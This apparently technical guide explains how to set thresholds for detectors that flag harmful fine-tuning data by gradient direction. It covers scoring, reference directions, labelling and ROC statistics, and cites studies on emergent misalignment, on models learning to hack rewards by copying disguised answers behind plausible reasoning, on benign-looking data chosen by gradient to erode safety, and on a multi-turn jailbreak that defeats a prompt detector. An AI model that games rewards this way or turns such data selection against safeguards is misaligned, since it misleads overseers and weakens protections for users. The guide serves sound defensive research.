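# Setting thresholds for detectors that flag harmful training updates by gradient direction

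## What a gradient-direction detector measures

A gradient-direction detector screens a language model's training data. It compares the change that a piece of data would make to the model with the change that would teach it a bad behaviour, such as helping with crimes. The data gets a high score if the two changes point the same way. Developers flag data that scores above a threshold, and may then delete it, send it to a person for review, or halt the training.

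Text that looks harmless can still do harm when a model is trained on it, so reading the data, though simpler, is not enough. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned (trained further) a safety-tuned chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers from which they had removed anything overtly harmful. The model complied fully with 13% of harmful requests after training on 100 random examples, and with 66.5% after training on 100 examples selected by gradient. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points and maths problems, which contain nothing for a toxic-content filter to flag.

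### From a training step to a score

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's answer, usually averaged over the answer's tokens. A low loss means a likely answer. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training in its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent, moves all the weights a short way against the gradient:

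θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(x; θ)

Here x is the training example, θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step.

Now take a second text r, a harmful answer that nobody intends to train on. For a short step, the loss on r changes by about its own gradient times the distance moved:

ℓ(r; θ′) − ℓ(r; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(r; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

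Putting the training step in place of (θ′ − θ) gives

ℓ(r; θ′) − ℓ(r; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(r; θ) · ∇ℓ(x; θ)

The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the loss on r falls, so training on x makes the harmful answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. This dot product, or a rescaled version of it, is called the alignment score, where "alignment" has the geometric sense of two arrows pointing the same way. The reference direction is the gradient of the loss on r, or an average of several such gradients.

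As an example, suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01, the reference gradient is (2, −1), and the loss on the whole reference answer is 2.000, which corresponds to a probability of 13.5%.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Loss on reference after the step | Probability of reference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 5 | 1.950 | 14.2% | 0.71 |
| B | (0.6, −0.3) | 1.5 | 1.985 | 13.7% | 1.00 |
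| C | (−1, 2) | −4 | 2.040 | 13.0% | −0.80 |

The derivation comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which calls the method TracIn and uses it to find mislabelled images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it in much the same form. The formula ignores terms of order η². Garima and colleagues tested this approximation on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. This result is reassuring for a single step, but a fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands. The gradients change along the way, so a score computed at the starting weights is a rougher guide to the loss at the end of the run.

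*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) adapted the method to pick fine-tuning data that teaches a language model a chosen skill. He et al. then simplified LESS and used it to find fine-tuning data that makes a model harmful.

### Dot product or cosine

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. In the table above, example A has the higher dot product because it does more to promote the harmful answer in one step, while example B has the higher cosine because it does nothing else. By the derivation, the dot product is the better measure of how far this step will move the model towards the bad behaviour.

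But a gradient's length also depends on how well the model predicts the text and how long the answer is. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard loss gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability p. It contains the factor (1 − p), so text that the model already predicts with confidence yields almost no gradient. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that longer answers have shorter gradients. Selecting data by the plain dot product therefore heavily favoured short examples and gave worse training data, which is why LESS uses the cosine. He and colleagues found the same preference for short sequences and also normalised their gradients.

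A detector's score can also reflect a gradient's length rather than its direction. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model through reinforcement learning (training on the model's own answers, weighted by reward) and tried to trace it back to the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient length alone, with no reference direction, was 4.2 to 4.5 times as precise as chance, and it matched or beat the best directed score in two of three runs. Switching to the cosine did not help, because most of what any method could detect was whether a step had trained the model at all. A length-only ranking is therefore a useful baseline for judging a detector.

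Still, the cosine discards gradient length, which can be informative. *Antibody* (2026) finds that, at the start of fine-tuning after standard safety tuning, harmful examples have larger gradients than benign ones. This fits the (1 − p) factor, because a model that has learned to refuse gives harmful answers a low probability. *CompassPlay* (2026) also compares the cosine and the dot product, but uses gradient alignment as a training signal and not as a detector. The dot product did better early on, but over the last quarter of the run the cosine gave a mean accuracy of 58.3%, against 56.0% for the dot product. This is weak evidence about detectors because it comes from a single pair of runs on a different task. Work on harmful data more often uses the cosine, mostly because of the answer-length problem.

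### What Adam and random projection do to the score

Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Its step therefore doesn't point exactly against the current gradient, so the derivation needs the actual step instead of the plain gradient step. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains that LESS makes this substitution only for the candidate. It compares the candidate's Adam update with the reference's plain gradient, because nobody trains on the reference.

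Adam's running averages depend on the data the model has already trained on, so Xia and colleagues first train briefly on a random 5% of the data to obtain them. The same example can therefore score differently at two points in one run, and a threshold set on raw gradients may not work for Adam-adjusted ones.

A gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable weights, so to save storage, detectors multiply it by a fixed random matrix and keep a much shorter list of numbers (8,192 in LESS). This random projection preserves dot products on average but adds some noise. For the cosine, the noise is about 1/√d, where d is the length of the shortened list. Nautiyal puts it at about 0.09 for d = 128, which is as large as some of the signals in that study. By the same formula, it is about 0.011 for d = 8,192. If two updates' scores differ by less than the noise, their order is unreliable,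 and a threshold that falls between them separates them by chance.

Leaving out part of the gradient is riskier than compressing it. An early version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 weights, which did not include the ones for the planted trigger word, so every score from it was invalid. Leaving out layers can work when a test supports the choice. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, keep only the last four blocks of the network because they found that two blocks separated their test items noticeably worse and six or eight added little.

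### Four ways to build the reference direction

The simplest reference is the mean gradient of a set of harmful answers. Under the dot product, scoring against the mean is the same as scoring against each answer and averaging. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi et al. (2025) found a weakness in this reference. A long harmful answer consists mostly of harmless words, and their gradients outweigh those of the few dangerous ones. They got better results with a reference made from training examples that a classifier had flagged and people had then confirmed as unsafe. To handle long answers, He et al. took gradients over only the first ten tokens, where a model usually either refuses or begins to comply.

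Subtracting safe answers is a further refinement. He and colleagues took ten harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer and with a safe one, averaged the gradients of each kind, and scored an example z by

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

which equals the dot product of g(z) with the single direction g_harm − g_safe. The subtraction cancels whatever the two kinds of answer share, such as being in English or being about the same request. Its effect was large. They fine-tuned on the 100 highest-scoring and the 100 lowest-scoring examples under each rule and measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests with which the model fully complied.

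| Data | Reference direction | Top 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful minus safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful minus safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When the gradient direction came from harmful answers alone, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most harmful, and no threshold can correct such a ranking. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded contrast between better and worse answers. A judge model rates several answers to each question, and the answers' gradients are then summed, each weighted according to how far its answer's rating is from the question's average.

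Cluster centroids suit a broad definition of harm, because a single mean gradient over fraud, self-harm and weapons may not point toward any of them. Reddy and colleagues clustered the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses and scored each training example against the centroids. LESS similarly computes one mean gradient per subtask and uses the highest of the resulting scores as the final one. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high by chance, so adding clusters raises benign scores, and the threshold has to rise with them.

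Reddy and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of the harmful-minus-safe rule. They used each method to remove 20% of a large fine-tuning dataset, then attacked a small Qwen model trained on the rest. The attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time after filtering by clusters, 46.3% after filtering by the harmful-minus-safe rule and 47.7% with no filtering. This shows that contrast does not guarantee a good filter, but not that it is useless, because the two methods differ in more than the subtraction.

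The last kind of reference needs no harmful answers. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the model a harmful request and uses its logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the first word of the reply. A refusal tends to start with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliance with "Sure". The logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" is a crude safety score with its own gradient, and an example is suspect if training on it would lower that score. One harmful request seems to be enough, since scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others. The method takes little compute, but it covers only behaviours that a refusal would prevent, so it misses harms such as bad medical advice in reply to an innocent question.

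*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach that replaces the words with a concept. It uses the gradient of a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The paper also tests faster versions that drop the weight gradients and compare activations with the probe directly. These faster versions are activation-based detectors, so their results may not carry over to gradient scores.

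All of these references share a weakness, because gradients respond strongly to form. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five question sets in seven answer formats. Gradients from different question sets in the same format had a cosine near 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same questions in different formats had a cosine near zero. If the harmful reference answers are numbered lists, recipes and packing lists will therefore score high too. Some of those may erode safety, as the experiment on Alpaca suggests, and others will be false alarms. A high score is evidence that an example makes certain texts more likely, but a separate test is needed to show whether it makes the model more dangerous.

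### What gets flagged, and how to count mistakes

A detector can score a single example, a batch, or a step. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so if the score is a dot product, the batch's score is the average of its examples' scores. If one example in a batch of 32 scores 5 and the rest score zero, the batch scores 0.16, which is easy to miss. A step is the change the optimiser makes after a batch. With Adam, that change includes momentum from earlier batches, so a step can look suspect even when its own batch is clean.

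A score for a whole step cannot show which part of the step is harmful. In Nautiyal's experiment, every answer in a step shared one score, and among the steps that had trained the model, no method did much better than random choice. "Update" means any change to the weights from one example, one batch or one step. A run is a sequence of updates, and a developer may also judge the run as a whole. For example, GradShield rejects a customer's entire fine-tuning request if repeated filtering does not produce a model that passes its tests.

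Suppose, for illustration, that a detector scores 1,000 updates of which 20 are harmful, and that someone has chosen a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four rates describe the outcome:

- The base rate is the share of all updates that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful updates that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
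- The false-positive rate is the share of benign updates that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged updates that are harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

If about 2% of updates are harmful and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of benign updates, about three of every four flags will be mistakes, because benign updates are so much more common. Real base rates can be even lower. Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe examples in a training set of about 41,800, a base rate of 0.23% (their text puts the ratio below 0.025%, but their counts give the higher figure).

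The derivation suggests zero as a natural threshold, since any positive product makes the harmful answer slightly more likely. In practice, a threshold of zero would flag a lot of ordinary data, if only because it shares a format with the reference. A detector ranks examples, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. Reddy and colleagues, for example, use their score only for ranking, and they chose to remove 20% of the examples rather than deriving that figure from the gradients.

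## Deciding which updates count as harmful

The example above took for granted that 20 of the 1,000 updates were harmful. In practice someone has to decide which ones they are, and a detector has no true-positive rate, false-positive rate or precision until they do. There are three common definitions:

- By content: an example is harmful if a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads it and finds it harmful.
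- By origin: an example is harmful if it comes from a dataset that someone built to be bad.
- By effect: an example is harmful if training with it makes a model behave worse than training without it.

A gradient score is a prediction of effect, so ideally developers would test it against effect. Content and origin are cheaper substitutes.

Judging examples by their content takes one reading each. However, it misses text that looks harmless but does harm when trained on, such as the lists and maths problems that He and colleagues picked out of Alpaca.

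Labeling examples by origin takes almost no work once the dataset exists, and it gives every example a clear label, which is convenient for benchmarks. But the label records what the dataset's builders intended. One of the datasets that Kowal and colleagues use includes arithmetic problems with deliberately wrong answers. In one, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the bad answer gives a total of 144 instead of 72. This example counts as misaligned by origin, but a judge looking for dangerous content would find none. Ordinary training data also has no such labels.

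Labelling updates by their effect on behaviour requires whole training runs, and the resulting labels depend on the model, the rest of the data and which behaviour the developer tests. It also still requires a judge. Paulo and colleagues have one language model grade another's answers from 0 to 9 and count any answer graded below 3 as misaligned. Grading the behaviour itself is better than grading the training text, but the judge's mistakes still affect which updates are labelled harmful.

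### How far the definitions disagree

Both of these papers study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and maths. In each, half the answers were ordinary and half were bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by estimated influence on an "evil" trait, and retrained on examples from different parts of the ranking. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model substantially more "evil" than training on everything. With the code dataset, the model trained on everything scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil", and the model trained on the selected subset scored about ten times that.

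This is weaker evidence than it looks that bad examples differ among themselves. Half of each full dataset was benign, so a selected subset may do more damage simply because it contains fewer good answers. A comparison between models is more telling. The insecure code did not misalign Llama-3.1-8B at all, so half of that dataset is harmful by origin and none of it shows harm by effect, at least for the two traits they tested, "evil" and sycophancy. (It may still have taught Llama to write insecure code.)

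Paulo and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed data because all their examples are bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, removed 20% of them using various methods, and retrained 12 times for each method. They compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful requests and answers are.

| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
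|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Some bad examples do more damage than others. The most influential tend to be absurd, such as telling a would-be programmer to get a certificate in typewriting. Among the least influential is a suggestion that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course. But a model trained only on these milder examples still becomes misaligned, so they are harmful too.

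WildGuard may be a poor representative of content judges because its makers didn't design it to grade career advice. So Paulo and colleagues also had a language model grade each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. The influence scores had an advantage because their reference direction came from the same questions as the final test. Building the direction from half of the questions gave much the same results, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the gap.

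The choice of definition also affects which detector looks better. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and measured each detector's AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random benign one. With examples labeled by origin, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998, and EK-FAC, a gradient method that also corrects for the curvature of the loss, had 0.9171. But removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20%, so the detector with the higher AUC was no better at preventing the harm.

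*LoRIF* (2026), which traces model outputs to training data, finds a similar gap between a text's topic and the effect of training on it. Retrieval by similar activations found more relevant examples than a gradient method called LoGRA (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale). But one extra training step on those examples raised the probability of the target answer far less than a step on LoGRA's examples, with an effect score of 0.144 against 0.546. This second test somewhat favours gradient methods, because a gradient predicts the effect of one step almost exactly.

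An example's effect also varies between models. Paulo and colleagues scored the same examples with models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. On car advice, most models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement between models. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. A label based on effect is therefore specific to the model it was measured on, and some labels borrowed from another model will probably be wrong.

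### Why researchers retrain on groups

A single example's effect is too small to measure by training once with the example and once without it. In the career-advice experiment, removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points. If their effects were equal and additive, each example would account for about 0.004 points. The rate for one run comes from 440 answers, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 2.4 points, or about 0.7 after averaging 12 runs. That is small enough to detect a 5-point effect clearly. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a single example's effect equally clearly would take about 1.4 million times as many runs (1,180 squared).

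Training is random because runs differ in their starting weights and the order of the data. Fixing both does not solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that slightly changing one starting weight made short runs disagree on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions. Removing an example disturbs training in a similar way, whatever the example contains.

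*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested the effect of removing single training examples from small image classifiers. The training sets had only 150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs, so each image was a relatively large part of the data. With random starting weights, the average p-value for the effect of a removal was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on the photographs, so the typical effect was indistinguishable from noise. With fixed starting weights and a varying data order, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. Fine-tuning a language model is closer to this second case because it starts from an existing model, but the datasets are usually much larger and each example matters less.

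Some researchers include the randomness of training in the definition of an example's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines the effect as the change in the whole distribution of models that training might produce. *f-INE* (2025) defines it by how easily a hypothesis test could distinguish runs with the example from runs without it. These definitions are sounder, but estimating the effects by retraining still takes many runs. *LoRIF* needed 2,550 runs of a small model, GPT-2, to measure the effects of 50 single examples in a set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and one model without each of the 50 examples.

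The effects of groups are much easier to measure. In the same paper, three runs per group were enough to show clear effects in a dataset of 232,585 text blocks. Removing the 1% of blocks ranked most helpful for predicting a passage raised the model's perplexity on that passage (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) by 2.87. Removing the bottom 1% lowered perplexity by 0.68. Both removals shortened training by the same amount, so the difference must come from which blocks were removed.

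Even a group needs more than one run. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random subsets of their data and compared two variances: λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If a researcher averages R runs per subset, the measured correlation between predicted and actual effects is

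measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

They found a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language model that classifies text, and 0.39 for GPT-2. With λ at 3.43, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.29 with one run per subset and 0.46 with five. With λ at 0.39, it would appear as 0.51 with one run and 0.58 with five. Estimating λ and correcting for it takes at least two runs per subset, because with a single run nobody can tell whether a low correlation comes from a bad detector or noisy training.

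Groups do not provide labels for individual examples, so they cannot be used to compute a false-positive rate, but they can show whether a ranking is right on average. Paulo and colleagues sorted their data into ten equal parts by influence and trained on each part alone. The most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Effects also do not simply add up, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above, since a random 5% of the data caused slightly more misalignment than all of it. A reasonable compromise is to compute error rates from origin or content labels, then retrain the model in question several times each with and without the flagged data to check that removing it makes a difference.

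### The hint-swap test for reward hacking

For reward hacking, researchers can label single examples without retraining the model. A model hacks its reward when it earns the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, so a researcher can close the loophole and see what happens.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy the number while writing out plausible reasoning. To label a correct answer, the researchers swapped the correct hint for a wrong one. For example, if the answer is 6 and the ID changes from 6 to 9, a model that still answers 6 has solved the problem; otherwise, it was relying on the hint.

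Replacing the hint with a wrong one is a stricter test than removing it. Without a hint, a model that had copied the number from the hint might solve the problem correctly and pass as honest. A wrong hint pulls it towards a wrong answer. The test can be too strict, because a model that is able to solve the problem but relies on the hint will fail too. A model may also fail by chance, which repeated attempts would reveal. Some loopholes are in the grading rather than the prompt, such as a grader that accepts any negative number. For these, the researchers graded the same answer again with the fault removed.

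*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test to label maths and code answers for its gradient-based detector, GRIFT. The third task is multiple-choice logic, where a model can earn reward by guessing and there is no hint to swap. For that task, GPT-5 labels each answer by content, judging whether the reasoning supports it. GRIFT's results on logic and on maths therefore measure agreement with two different definitions of reward hacking.

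The hint swap shows how a model reached an answer but does not measure what training on that answer would do. Using it to label updates therefore assumes that training on a hacked answer teaches hacking, which is probably true because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward. The labels can also become outdated, since a model may solve a problem honestly early in training and copy the hint later.

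### What wrong labels do to the measured results

Whatever the definition, some labels will be wrong. Let a be the share of the "harmful" set that is really benign, and b the share of the "benign" set that is really harmful. If the errors are random, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give their exact effect on the AUC, which can be written as

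observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

To see why, draw one example from each set. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the chance that the "harmful" example scores higher is then the true AUC. Both are wrong with probability ab, and the chance is then 1 minus the true AUC. Otherwise exactly one label is wrong, so the two examples are really of the same kind and the chance is one half. Weighting each chance by the probability of its case and adding the results gives the formula.

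Suppose a detector has a true AUC of 0.95, a is 20% and b is 5%. The observed AUC is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.84, and even a perfect detector would reach only 0.875. The distance between AUC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for all detectors tested on the same labels, so their order by AUC stays the same.

A threshold is more exposed, because it depends on the false-positive rate:

observed false-positive rate = (1 − b) × true false-positive rate + b × true true-positive rate

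If the detector catches 50% of harmful examples and flags 1% of benign ones, its false-positive rate measured with the same labels would be 3.5%. A developer who raised the threshold to bring the measured rate down to 1% would miss more harmful examples, and many of the "false alarms" this removed would have been correct flags.

When harm is rare, even a judge that seems accurate can produce a "harmful" set with many benign examples in it. If 200 of 10,000 examples are harmful, a judge that recognises 90% of them and mislabels 1% of the rest will label 180 harmful and 98 benign examples as harmful. The benign share of that set, a, is then 35%, and a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would score only 0.79 against the judge's labels.

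Real labelling errors are seldom random. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan) shows that for a broad class of errors that depend on the example, a method that approaches the best possible AUC on the noisy labels also does so on the true ones, given enough data. This is reassuring about training a detector on such labels, but the simple correction above no longer holds. If the judge and the detector both mistake numbered lists for dangerous instructions, their shared errors may raise the observed AUC above the true one. Before correcting any figure, it is therefore worth relabelling a random sample from each set more carefully, to estimate a and b and to see whether the errors share a format or a topic.

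## Measuring how well the score separates harmful from benign updates

After labelling some updates as harmful and others as benign, a developer scores both groups and compares the results. Harmful updates should score higher on average, but the two groups' scores nearly always overlap. When they do, no threshold catches every harmful update without also flagging some benign ones, so it is worth measuring the overlap before choosing a threshold.

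### Signal detection theory and d′

Engineers and psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name signal detection theory, starting with signals in noisy communication channels. Green and Swets (1966) summarised the early work in a textbook, and Macmillan and Creelman (1991) wrote a later guide. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person on a foggy street who must decide whether someone is coming. The person combines faint shapes and sounds into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies even when the situation is the same, but it is usually larger when someone is there. The person answers "yes" when it exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

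For a gradient detector, the number is the alignment score and the criterion is the threshold. The standard model assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The separation between them is then

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean benign score) / standard deviation

If benign updates have a mean cosine of 0.02, harmful ones have a mean of 0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.04 in both groups, d′ is 1.5.

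Let c be the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the benign mean, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Then

false-positive rate = Φ(−c)

true-positive rate = Φ(d′ − c)

With d′ at 1.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 standard deviations cuts the false-positive rate from 16% to 2.3% and the true-positive rate from 69% to 31%. The detector still separates harmful from benign updates equally well, because d′ has not changed. d′ measures how well an observer can tell the two cases apart, and the criterion measures how ready the observer is to say "yes". Landy considers this distinction the main benefit of the theory.

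The same equations give d′ from a published pair of rates:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

The example detector that caught 80% of harmful updates and flagged 5% of benign ones has a d′ of about 2.5. A detector that catches 60% and flags 1% has a d′ of about 2.6, so the two separate harmful from benign updates about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds.

### The ROC curve and its area

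An ROC curve shows every trade-off between the true positive rate and the false positive rate that a set of scores allows, whatever the shape of the score distributions. Suppose a developer has scored five harmful and five benign updates. The curve starts with a threshold above all ten scores, where both rates are zero. The developer then lowers the threshold past one score at a time.

| Score just passed | Label | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
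|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Harmful | 20% | 0% |
| 0.35 | Harmful | 40% | 0% |
| 0.31 | Benign | 40% | 20% |
| 0.28 | Harmful | 60% | 20% |
| 0.22 | Harmful | 80% | 20% |
| 0.19 | Benign | 80% | 40% |
| 0.15 | Benign | 80% | 60% |
| 0.10 | Harmful | 100% | 60% |
| 0.06 | Benign | 100% | 80% |
| −0.03 | Benign | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, moving up a step for each harmful update's score and right a step for each benign update's score. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up and then across, while a random detector's curve stays near the diagonal.

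The area under this curve (AUC) is 0.80. If every harmful update is paired with every benign one, the harmful update scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives the same figure. A tie would count as half.

Under the equal-variance model, the AUC follows directly from d′. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The chance that this difference is positive is

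AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 1 therefore gives an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92.

### The insecure-code experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code with the unrelated bad behaviour it can cause, the emergent misalignment described above. They used 6,000 examples of insecure code, 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code: a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming, had Claude 5 Opus pick out the clearly misaligned answers, and used the gradients of those answers as the reference. Each example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and these reference gradients.

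They repeated the test with the original models, from before the insecure-code training, and with the two models' bad answers swapped. The values in the last two columns below are converted using the equal-variance model, not measured.

| Model that supplies gradients | Source of the bad answers | AUC | d′ | Predicted true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral | 0.865 | 1.56 | 22% |
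| Mistral, fine-tuned | Qwen | 0.832 | 1.36 | 17% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.37 | 2.5% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Mistral | 0.247 | −0.97 | 0.05% |
| Mistral, original | Mistral | 0.431 | −0.25 | 0.5% |
| Mistral, original | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Qwen, original | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.18 | 1.6% |
| Qwen, original | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.12 | 1.4% |

Even with the best AUC, 0.865, a threshold that flags 1% of secure examples would catch only just over a fifth of the insecure ones. For Qwen, whose AUC is 0.604, a threshold set at the same 1% rate would catch 2.5% of them, compared with 1% for flagging at random.

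The results for the original models matter most for screening, because a developer who wants to remove data before training has only the original model. Those AUCs are 0.431 and 0.552. Original Qwen models of other sizes did little better, with AUCs from 0.507 at half a billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion. The result of 0.865 was available only after the harmful training, so it supports using the score to trace misbehaviour back to its source, but not to prevent it. Reddy and colleagues' filter for the Tulu 3 dataset did use an original model and did improve safety, but its reference answers were ordinary unsafe ones. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link from insecure code to unrelated misbehaviour is less direct and depends more on the particular model.

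They conclude that the connection appears in the gradients only after a model has become misaligned. But the result could also arise because the fine-tuned models had already trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, since a model's gradients on text it has learned can differ from those on text it has not. Scoring insecure code that the models had never seen would help distinguish the two explanations. The test also labels examples by origin, so it measures whether the score recognises insecure code, not whether each example did harm. When Reddy and colleagues tested their gradient method against an effect of training, namely which maths problems a model newly solved, the AUC was 0.684.

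With 6,000 code examples in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.005. The AUC of 0.431 is therefore clearly below 0.5, and chance in the choice of examples explains little of the difference. The choice of reference answers adds uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include.

Reversing a score whose AUC is below one half improves it for that reference but can make it worse for another. For fine-tuned Qwen, reversal would raise the AUC from 0.247 to 0.753 with Mistral's answers but lower it from 0.604 to 0.396 with Qwen's own, and a developer with a new reference would not know which case applied. Sheta and Masoudi (2026) warn against such reversals for the same reason in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* They tested GradSafe, a detector that screens users' prompts instead of training data. It computes the gradient for answering "Sure" to a prompt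 and takes its cosine with a reference built from unsafe prompts. When it scored users' messages in groups of three, its AUC was 0.76 on attacks written by people and 0.305 on successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that leads up to a harmful request through innocent questions. Reversing the score would raise the AUC on the Crescendo attacks to 0.695 but lower it on the human-written ones to 0.24.

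### Why one AUC can mean very different detection rates

The figure of 22% depends on the assumption that harmful and benign scores are equally spread out. Let the benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful scores a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. Then

true-positive rate = Φ((m − c)/s)

AUC = Φ(m/√(1 + s²))

Many pairs of m and s produce the same AUC. Here are three that produce 0.865:

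| Spread of harmful scores | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of benign scores | 1.4% | 46% |
| Equal | 22% | 61% |
| Twice that of benign scores | 53% | 72% |

When harmful scores are more spread out, some of them lie far above nearly all benign scores, so the ROC curve rises steeply at the left and flattens later. When they are less spread out, the curve rises slowly at first and more steeply later. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms has to use the left end of the curve, where the three detectors differ almost fortyfold.

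Unequal spreads are common in practice. Plotting both rates as Φ⁻¹ values gives a straight line with a slope of 1 under the equal-variance model, and a slope of 1/s when the spreads are unequal. Swets, the psychologist who co-wrote the 1966 textbook, found that real ROC curves tend to be straight on these axes but vary in slope. He also argued that no measure of accuracy is model-free, since each implies an ROC curve of a particular shape. Anyone who reports d′ should therefore first check that the curve's slope on these axes is near 1.

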